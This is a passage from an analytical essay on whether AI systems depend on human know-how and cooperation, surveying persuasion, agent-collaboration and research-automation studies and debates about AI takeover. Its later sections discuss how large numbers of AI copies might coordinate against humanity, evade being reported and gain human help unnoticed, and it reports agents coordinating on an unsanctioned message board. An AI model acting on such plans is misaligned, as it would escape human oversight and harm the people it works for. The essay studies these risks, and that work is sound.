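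There is stronger evidence that training improves persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade, after pretraining, increased its effect by as much as 51%, which would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into one of about 15 points. Better prompts increased the effect by as much as 27%. The researchers expect these methods to matter more than making models larger or tailoring messages to the individual.

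A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it better at engineering. The model may even get worse at engineering, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, the training worked largely by getting models to use more of the information available to them, so it built on knowledge they already had. The 51% gain was also the largest the researchers found, so other models may have gained much less.

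### Leaving a subject out of the text

Developers can also filter pretraining data, removing documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is about this method. In principle, the model then doesn't learn about that subject but learns the rest as usual. Its remaining knowledge still comes from human writing, so filtering doesn't make any technical skill independent of human culture. It does show that a model can learn some knowledge from a common source without learning all of it.

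Filtering a branch of engineering out of training data would probably be easier than filtering out social life. Papers on one family of viruses have a distinctive vocabulary, so a program can find most of them, but nearly all writing contains knowledge about people. Repair manuals warn about mistakes readers are likely to make, and programmers' forums are full of flattery, impatience and excuses. Deleting every novel, love letter and propaganda leaflet would still leave a model with plenty of evidence about how people treat one another.

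A stricter filter could keep only code, formal proofs and tables of measurements. A model trained on these might come close to having engineering skill without social skill, and developers could improve it with rewards from proof checkers and simulators. It would still depend on the people who devised the programming languages and took the measurements. It would also start at a serious disadvantage in engineering, because people explain most of what they know about machines in ordinary prose.

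## Do AI systems need to teach and cooperate to add to know-how?

An AI system could inherit human know-how without being able to extend it. A model could learn everything people have written about metallurgy, for example, and still be unable to make a better alloy. Humans extended their know-how by teaching one another and dividing up the work. They had little choice, because a person's skills are lost at death unless someone else has learned them, and nobody lives long enough to learn every trade. Software can be preserved, and one model can learn something about nearly every trade, so AI systems might add to know-how without relying on teaching and cooperation as humans did.

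### Copies, lessons and notes

The most faithful way to pass on a model's abilities is to copy its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit network link can carry in about 13 minutes. The copy can do everything the original can, including things that nobody could put into words. A human apprentice takes years and usually ends up slightly worse than the master. (The copy also makes all of the original's mistakes, and somebody has to pay for the computers that run it.)

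The weights contain only what the model learned in training, though, and in most current systems they don't change while people use the model. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, spends a week finding out why a program crashes. Its findings are in the text it is working from, so a fresh copy of the model won't have them unless somebody passes on that text as well as the weights.

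Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much gets lost at this point, using 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or "life", earns a score from 0 to 5. In one setup, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which is enough to state all the rules of any of these worlds.

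All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four lives. But when Liu gave each new agent the complete record of earlier lives instead of a note, there was no measurable loss, at least on the worlds where notes had caused the largest losses. Human teachers can't give an apprentice a complete record of their own experience.

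In chains of the two strongest models, a correct rule in one note survived into the next almost nine times out of ten, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven. A rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations, and a writer who doesn't yet see their importance leaves them out. When writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for one of these models and 82% for the other. In Henrich's model, an apprentice falls short by missing something the expert does, whereas here the writer usually hadn't worked out the rule either.

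People may be better at this. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But each agent in Liu's worlds faced a new layout, so it couldn't just follow its predecessor's route. Nobody has yet tested people on the same worlds.

Training one model on another's output is closer to ordinary teaching. In Zhuang (2025), *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, four small models solved mathematics problems separately and checked one another's answers. A solution entered a shared store only if every other model approved it, and the models then trained on the stored solutions. Their average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. The best method that trained each model without the group raised scores by less.

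The four models' average score rose from about 41.5 to 54.8 with the checking but fell to 37.8 without it, so learning from one another's unchecked answers seems to have made them worse. When the store remained but the models weren't trained on it, the average was 45.5.

| Method | What the learner gets | Main cost | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaching | What the teacher can say or show, and the pupil can take in | Months or years of both people's time | Unspoken details and copying errors |
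| Copying weights | Everything the model learned in training | Computers to run the copy | Anything the model worked out after training |
| Training on another model's output | Whatever its answers reveal | Computing to produce, check and learn from the answers | Skills that don't show in the answers |
| Passing on the full record | Every observation and action | Reading a long text | Very little, if the learner can take in the whole record |
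| Leaving a short note | The writer's conclusions | Almost nothing | Observations that nobody has made sense of yet |

Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of how much faithful copying could help. Among 1,000 human learners, a skill with a difficulty ratio of 8 declines by about 0.5β per generation. If each learner starts as a perfect copy of the expert, α is zero, and the formula gives an improvement of about 7.5β. But this assumes that β stays the same, that is, that the copies' later results vary as widely as people's do.

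Developers have started to use something like this method. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a system that periodically copies a research agent's accumulated files into several parallel branches and clears the conversation in each. The branches explore separately, and the system continues from the one with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this consistently beat one continuous run with the same amount of computing. Clearing the conversation while keeping the files may have helped agents that were stuck.

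### Was language a one-off gain?

Some people in the debate about AI risk argue that machines will not outstrip humans by as much as humans outstrip other animals. On their account, humans may be only somewhat cleverer than other primates, perhaps by half, and owe the rest of their lead to language, which let them exchange complicated ideas and build on them over generations. An AI system trained on human writing already has language, so it can't gain that advantage again. The gap between chimpanzees and humans would then be a poor guide to how far machines might surpass humans, and we might get artificial geniuses but nothing incomprehensibly smarter.

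Supporters of this argument point to children who grew up among animals and were apparently not much better than animals at solving problems. This is weak evidence, because such children missed out on far more than language.

The usual reply is that if humans got ahead by passing on what they knew, machines should get further ahead, because they can do it much better. Training a student to the level of an exceptional teacher is notoriously hard, but a machine teacher could be copied with almost nothing lost. It may even become possible to merge what two systems have learned. Humans also presumably began to accumulate know-how as soon as they were barely able to, so there is no reason to think that human language is close to the best possible way of doing it.

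People who think language was a one-off gain can accept that AI systems would benefit from copying and speed. They argue that the source of the advantage still matters, because people could restrict communication among many moderately clever copies and still get useful work from them. Their critics answer that a group much smarter than any group of humans would be about as hard to supervise as one very smart machine.

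The reply is more convincing about preserving know-how, where Liu's agents that inherited a full record are evidence for it, than about producing know-how. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, copying helped only after someone had learned something worth copying. If a model can't improve an alloy, a thousand copies of it won't either, unless they try different things and can tell which attempts worked.

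### Did humans escape a bottleneck that AI training lacks?

There is also disagreement about whether AI could rise as suddenly as humans did. One side argues that humans leapt ahead because they started passing on learning that had previously been lost. When most animals die, nearly all of their learning is lost, and their species change only through slight shifts in their genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. If human culture saves just one ten-thousandth of them, each generation inherits more than 100,000 adjustments' worth of learning, while its genes have changed by only one step.

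AI developers don't throw learning away on anything like that scale. They usually train a new model from scratch, but each major model takes several times as much computing as the one before. If it takes k times as much, then all the earlier models together, as a fraction of the newest one, used:

1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

For k = 4 this is a third, and for k = 10 it is a ninth, so the gain would be modest even if developers could recover everything that went into earlier models. People who make this argument accept that AI progress could still speed up sharply, for example if AI systems took over AI research. But they deny that human evolution is evidence for such a speed-up, because the cause would be different.

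Critics dispute this history. Young animals also learn by imitating their parents, and they inherit surroundings that their parents have altered. If passing on more had been so valuable, there was plenty of time for animals that did so to evolve. Perhaps it was not worth much until something else changed. For example, ideas may have begun to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, so that culture became a search process in its own right, through which people discovered fire, symbols and trade. The human capacity to absorb so much from others could then be a result of the leap in human abilities rather than its cause. The critics conclude that we don't understand what happened well enough to say that AI training lacks whatever made the difference.

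A defender can answer that animals' other channels don't let improvements build up, so they were never much of a substitute for speech. But the argument shouldn't rely much on the figure of 100,000, because the fraction that culture saves is a guess and nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a change in a gene pool. The critics are right that this uncertainty makes the argument less secure, but it isn't a positive reason to expect a leap.

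The comparison with training also leaves out what agents learn while they work. Someone can explain a new idea to a model in one conversation and have to explain it again in the next. Unless the system saves its notes, what an agent works out is lost when its session ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If millions of sessions could build on one another, developers might recover much of this learning. How useful that would be depends on whether agents discover things that others can use.

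### Groups that build on one another's work

Language-model agents can show the beginnings of cumulative culture. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents invented languages and passed some of them to newcomers, including newcomers who could not have constructed them alone. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on one another's earlier creations and formed institutions. This happened only when environmental pressure, limits on the agents' abilities and lasting shared artifacts reinforced one another, and greater scale, intelligence or creativity was not enough.

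We can't tell from either result whether a group does better than one agent working for longer. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, using a task called Parameter Golf. Agents edited a program that trains a very small language model within strict limits on size and time, and an outside evaluator measured how well the resulting model predicted text. Each arrangement had 200 trials.

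| Arrangement | Reduction in prediction error | Trials that improved the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record of trials | 0.73% | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 0.60% | 10 |
| One agent | 0.52% | 14 |
| Agents without the shared record | 0.33% | 3 |

Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement once, so the order of the top three could be due to luck. The difference in speed is much clearer. At the rates they report, one agent needed about 88 hours for its 200 trials and the ten specialists needed about 11.

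The specialists differed only in their instructions. One was told to concentrate on data compression, for example, and another on the order in which the model received its data. Jones argues that human inventors specialise largely because learning a field takes so long. An AI specialist has had the same training as the other agents and can change field as soon as it gets a different prompt. Dividing the work can still save time and keep ten agents from all making the most obvious change, but a lack of learning time doesn't force them to specialise.

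*AutoScientists* (2026) also finds a benefit from sharing. On a similar task with a starting error score of 0.998, a team that shared its findings lowered the score to 0.9777, while the best of six isolated agents reached 0.9833. The isolated agents ran fewer experiments (50 against 71), which may explain part of the gap. Those that made progress ended up with incompatible designs, so nobody could simply combine their improvements.

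Agents that share notes can still interfere with one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents rewriting the same piece of software that built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. In one case, an agent had announced its plan, but the other would have found out only by rereading the right note. These agents needed to coordinate in the ordinary sense, as two builders on one site do.

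AI systems may not need the incentives that keep human specialists working for one another, since copies don't have to earn a living. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) still gives its agents a credit ledger, reputations and competitions for grants. About ten thousand agents have done research in this system and filed about 150 proposals, of which a few tens became projects. This shows that agents can operate such institutions, but not that they need them. *Agora* (2026) provides a shared public memory for agents that have no common manager or conversation. Agents also sometimes communicate on a large scale without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating for days on an unsanctioned message board. There were about 1,200 of them, according to Greenblatt's own summary.

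### Research with and without a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave research problems to agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the code and score to a shared forum. The teams made progress on all ten kinds of behaviour, and their best methods also worked on larger models. For seven of the ten, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven.

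That contest favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. A better-matched test compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar.

To see what sharing contributed, they removed the forum in one run, and the team closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect behaviour instead of 23.3%. In another comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, so what the agents inherited from human researchers may have mattered at least as much as what they told one another. These were single runs on the same problem, and the two intact teams' scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differed by about as much as the forum appeared to add. The forum's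 effect could be noise, unless the two comparisons stopped at different points.

In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the possible improvement in seven days. Claude agents that shared findings and code recovered almost all of it after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work.

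In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

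The two agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

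Having a score probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Henrich's learners can improve a craft because they know whose nets are best. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise knew which training methods were best, because an evaluator ranked every attempt. On an open-ended question, an agent has to judge for itself which idea is worth another week of work. Doctoral students learn much of that judgement by working with a supervisor, so it may be tacit knowledge that is hard to learn from human writing, though neither study tested this.

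The comparison is imperfect because Kirgis and colleagues held their agents to the standard of papers that people had spent months on. They also studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to defend. Newer models may do better.

### Do copies think alike?

Human groups combine ideas in new ways because their members know different things. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, and there are signs that their ideas converge. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on the problem of excessive agreement with users, 98% of their methods were of one type. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two agents that explored differently at first, then drifted towards the same solution as they watched a shared leaderboard. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related problem, "algorithmic mode collapse",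 in which agents rely on an ever smaller range of edits because those edits reliably raise the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

Some of this convergence comes from agents sharing results rather than from their being copies, and sharing can have the same effect in human groups. Developers can counteract it fairly easily. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) withhold the favoured hypothesis from agents at the start and let them exchange findings only after they have recorded their own. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting any method that an AI judge found insufficiently novel. On two problems, this raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66, while the human proposals averaged 36 and 41. The unusual methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the tests the agents were trying to do well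 on, but in a separate audit one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

More variety isn't always useful, either. Chen and colleagues found no relation between how widely the agents explored and how much their scores improved, and giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not help. A narrow search may be good enough when a problem has a known type of solution and a quick test.

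Variety probably matters more for catching mistakes. A copy that checks another copy's work has the same blind spots, so it may approve the same error. This may be one reason a mixed population in Zhuang's experiments improved faster and further than groups of similar models. Yet even models from rival companies may not be very independent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways as Claude. Developers could make copies more independent by giving them different data or different physical experiments to run. The copies would then learn different things and again have something to teach one another.

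## What does this change in arguments about AI takeover?

The second-species argument assumes that a machine would gain power by being more intelligent than a person. But if people are powerful mainly because they inherit know-how and work in groups, being more intelligent than one person might not give a machine much power. Some writers who accept this account of human power find it reassuring about AI, while others think it makes a sudden rise in AI abilities more likely.

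### Alice and Bob

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob's society also coordinates far better. Alice might occasionally go to a meeting where several tribes trade, while Bob has banks and instant messages.

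Grace doubts that intelligence gives someone a huge advantage over others with the same know-how, because geniuses today live much like everyone else. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is substantial but not enough for anyone to take over a country.

The same reasoning implies a limit on what one superhuman system could do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. If producing a new weapon takes a workforce of that size, Grace argues, we shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to produce a better one. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can afford more of the technology that others use, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

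A machine would need access to human know-how to match even a modern genius, and some of that know-how isn't on the internet. For example, people pick up customs by living among others, and a factory's owner can use the ideas of the people who built it even if nobody has written them down.

The machine would also need a place in society. Bob's power depends on whether he has a job, is a citizen and can get people to listen to him, and humans may not grant AI systems any of these things. The owners of an AI system would probably sell its work and keep the money. Its ideas would then add to the technology that everyone shares, but the system itself would gain little.

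Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people both at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. If she is right, AI systems may be in an even stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence suggests, which makes Alice and Bob much less reassuring than they seemed.

She also allows that in some fields the best few people matter more than the number of people. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve a 10, even together. The first machine to solve a 10 then overtakes all of society while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

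### How Grace's guesses have held up

GPT-6 Astra has since solved Erdős problems that no mathematician had solved, which is close to Grace's exception. No AI system has done anything comparable to the Manhattan Project, which needed mines, factories and government money as well as ideas.

Her guess about absorbing information looks right for written knowledge. It is less certain for practical know-how, because AI helped beginners in a laboratory only a little. The evidence on coordination is also mixed. OpenAI's agents have coordinated for days without permission, but agents working on the same program have duplicated each other's work.

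People have given AI systems useful roles without giving them rights. Companies let agents write software, and researchers let them run experiments with their own computing budgets. An AI system can therefore get some of what Bob gets from society without being a citizen, although its owners can take this away.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. For example, someone could grant that one slightly superhuman system can't take over, but expect a much more capable one to come later. If nothing else changed, some later system would presumably be capable enough. But people will also have better tools by then, and other AI systems to help them keep control. The example of Alice and Bob doesn't show which side would improve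 faster.

### Steps that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding argues against the comparison with chimpanzees. He says that symbolic language and technology that improves over generations were each a gain that can be made only once, like the step from zero to one. A future machine could predict the motion of the planets more accurately than we do, but that would be a small advance compared with going from no physics to the physics we have.

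He adds that these steps happened mostly between early humans and modern ones, because of culture. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. A better brain, or a better machine, might therefore achieve little by itself.

Vinding also denies that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of computation and of minds.

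Even if this is true, a side that understands its opponent in general terms can still lose. British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians both had language and know-how built up over generations, but the British still took the island. Differences that Vinding would call quantitative can be disastrous for the weaker side. There may also be further differences in kind, where one side has an ability the other lacks entirely. For example, developers can copy a model in minutes, but no human society has ever been able to copy an expert.

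Vinding's evidence from chess can be used against him as well. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If that difference is d, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3600. Vinding concludes that the range of human ability is wide and that the best human is fairly close to the limit, which contradicts the common picture of all humans bunched near the bottom of a long scale. The remaining gap of 718 points is small compared with the human range, but it would still give the best human an expected score of 0.016 per game against a perfect player, or fewer than two points from 100 games.

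How far this applies outside chess depends on how much room for improvement there is. Grace points out that no machine can beat good players at noughts and crosses, and that forks are already about as good as they can be. She expects more room in contests such as military or commercial strategy, where the value of a skill depends on how good the opponent is.

Progress since 2020 has weakened one inference from Vinding's chess example. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, so we might expect them to cross the human range slowly in other fields too. But within about a year, OpenAI's models went from finding existing solutions to Erdős problems to solving open ones. This speed may be partly due to the inherited know-how that Vinding emphasises, since a model trained on human writing doesn't have to start as a beginner.

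His main conclusion was that a single AI system is unlikely to suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. None has done so yet, though the systems he had in mind would be more capable than today's.

### The case for a sudden jump

Others start from the same account of human success and reach the opposite conclusion. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes, yet the lineages separated fairly recently in evolutionary terms. Something must have begun to produce much larger gains at around the human level, so AI research might also reach a point where small improvements have large effects.

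Sceptics can reply that evolution did not select for human-style success, or that individual humans may not be much cleverer than other apes. The theory of cumulative culture offers an answer to both objections. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, natural selection rewards useful knowledge, and know-how can accumulate rapidly even if no individual is brilliant at working things out alone.

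If the same is true of AI, progress depends first on how well systems learn by themselves. Once they pass some threshold, learning from one another becomes useful, and their abilities rise very quickly. AI systems might not need a special mechanism for social learning. One theory holds that humans built their ability to learn from others out of general abilities such as memory and attention. If that's right, an AI system with enough of those abilities could do the same.

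Language models have developed in a different order from humans. They begin with social learning, by predicting human writing, and do much of their trial-and-error learning afterwards. They may therefore already have much of the gain from social learning. Agents that share discoveries could still produce another jump, but in the Parameter Golf experiment, ten specialists with a shared record did only slightly better than one agent given the same number of trials.

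Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also attributes the human leap to culture. But he denies that this leap gives any reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability (the "sharp left turn" of his title), because AI training doesn't discard what has been learned, whereas what other animals learn is lost when they die.

There is a similar disagreement about traditions that people follow without understanding them, such as the long preparation of cassava. If much of human power consists of such traditions, a machine as clever as a person would start out missing a great deal, which suggests slow progress. But a machine might be much better than people at finding out which steps matter and why, and would then understand part of the source of human power better than humans do. The outcome depends on how easily the machine can experiment.

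People who agree that humans owe their power to culture can therefore still disagree about how fast AI will improve, because they may disagree about whether AI systems still have much to gain from learning from one another.

### The argument from numbers

Even if Grace is right that one clever machine can't match a society, there might be enough machines to form a society of their own. Holden Karnofsky argues this in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which assumes that AI systems have no more than roughly human abilities.

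His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that developers build the first human-level system around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The AI's developers could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry if such a population wanted to bring down our civilisation.

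A later estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* from October 2025, shows how uncertain such figures are. It puts OpenAI's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person's thinking in a working day amounts to about 240,000 tokens, that equals 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's software work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrives at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each worker needs would give only about 1.2 million on the same computers. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only tasks that models can already do, so its workers aren't the all-round workers he describes.

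AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That would amount to the thinking time of 50 million people.

The size of the first population of human-level AI systems matters most if those systems can't quickly make themselves much smarter. *Counting AGIs* points out that human effort might still account for most progress if there are very few such systems.

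Karnofsky openly assumes that the copies coordinate against humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this may require superhuman coordination, with something like a central body that keeps an up-to-date picture of the world and directs all the copies. If so, the argument still depends on superhuman ability, though in the group rather than in each copy.

The objection has some force, but human armies and companies coordinate hundreds of thousands of people by ordinary means. Copies of an AI may coordinate more easily because they start with the same knowledge and often think alike. But they may also make the same mistakes, and a command structure takes time to build and is hard to hide.

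Grace would ask how much of the copies' work goes into gaining power, and how much into the jobs people have given them. Karnofsky's premise removes that question. If only one in a thousand of 300 million copies worked on a takeover, that would still be 300,000 workers, three times the Manhattan Project's workforce. But a government supplied the Manhattan Project with uranium, land and electricity, and these copies would have to get such things from somebody.

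Karnofsky expects AI systems to get some people's help, which takes social skill, but no more than many humans have. In his argument, AI systems could therefore take over without superhuman engineering or social skill, if there are enough copies and they work together.

### Four cases

Social learning may have made human technology and cooperation inseparable in how they arose, in how they are used, or in how much credit each deserves for human dominance. Of these, dependence in use matters for a takeover, because it determines whether an AI system needs anyone's help. Whether the system has inherited human know-how also matters. The table shows what social skill a takeover would require for each combination of these two factors.

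| | Can act without people's cooperation | Needs people's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Has not inherited know-how** | None, but extraordinary technical ability | Ordinary if people have already given it money or authority, probably superhuman if not |
| **Has inherited know-how** | None to obtain help | Ordinary if people cooperate for their own reasons, perhaps superhuman if they are on their guard |

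A system with neither human know-how nor human help would be like Alice with a body that never tires. It would have to rediscover metallurgy, chemistry and much else by experiment. AlphaGo Zero did something similar for Go, but it was given the exact rules and could play as many games as needed. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that machines could learn from much less evidence than humans need. One yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of a set of equally likely hypotheses, so finding the right one among a million takes at least 20 observations. Human science presumably uses far more. But reaching that minimum would require every experiment to split the possibilities evenly, and smelting a trial batch of ore takes hours however clever the experimenter is. No existing system comes close to working without human know-how and help, and developers have little reason to aim for that when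 human writing is so cheap.

A system that lacks know-how and depends on other people resembles Bob, who can't make a telephone or grow coffee but gets both because he has money and a place in society. A system in his position would need only ordinary social skill to keep what people had already given it. A system that started with nothing to offer would have to persuade experts to work for it and hand over control, which would probably take superhuman skill. But people also learn social skill largely from others, so a system that had learned nothing from people would probably lack it. The realistic case is a model that developers have trained on ordinary writing but not on some branch of engineering. It could be very persuasive and still depend on human engineers. Persuasion experiments show that models can change opinions, but not that a model could run an organisation whose work it didn't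 understand.

Today's language models have inherited a great deal of know-how but need people for nearly all physical work. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than humans and that developers rarely show them applying a skill to new tasks. People cooperate with AI systems mostly because the systems are useful. They supply electricity and follow advice without being charmed into it, much as a graphite miner works without knowing what the pencils will be used to write. As long as people don't realise that they are helping a system to gain control, the system may need no more social skill than a competent employee.

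If people were suspicious, the system would have to win over some who had strong reasons to refuse. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and that people generally distrust, but that are so persuasive that people are always at risk of handing them power. The persuasion experiments are only weak evidence for this. The participants had little reason to resist, and most of the effect on their attitudes faded, whereas running a power station takes lasting cooperation.

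Talking to more people would help such a system find supporters but also make exposure more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 people reports it. Better persuasion could lower the risk of a report, but the system would need to be reliable as well as persuasive.

A system that has inherited know-how and can use it with machines alone would not need social skill to get help, though understanding people would still help it predict how they might respond. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how the economy might reach this point. AI systems would first direct human workers, then robots would replace those workers in fully autonomous factories, and eventually very small machines would build things. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days, though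 growth would start more slowly.

Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that robots are physical objects, so they can't be copied like software. People would therefore probably have time to notice the robot factories and set conditions on them. However, an AI system might not need a whole autonomous economy. Like the hunter with a limited supply of cartridges, it might manage with the machines it already had if they lasted long enough for what it wanted to do.

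People also have strong reasons to build the robots. Denain and Rivière write that a robot able to replace human workers at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand. Companies competing to sell such robots could therefore remove AI systems' dependence on human labour without any AI system persuading them to do so.
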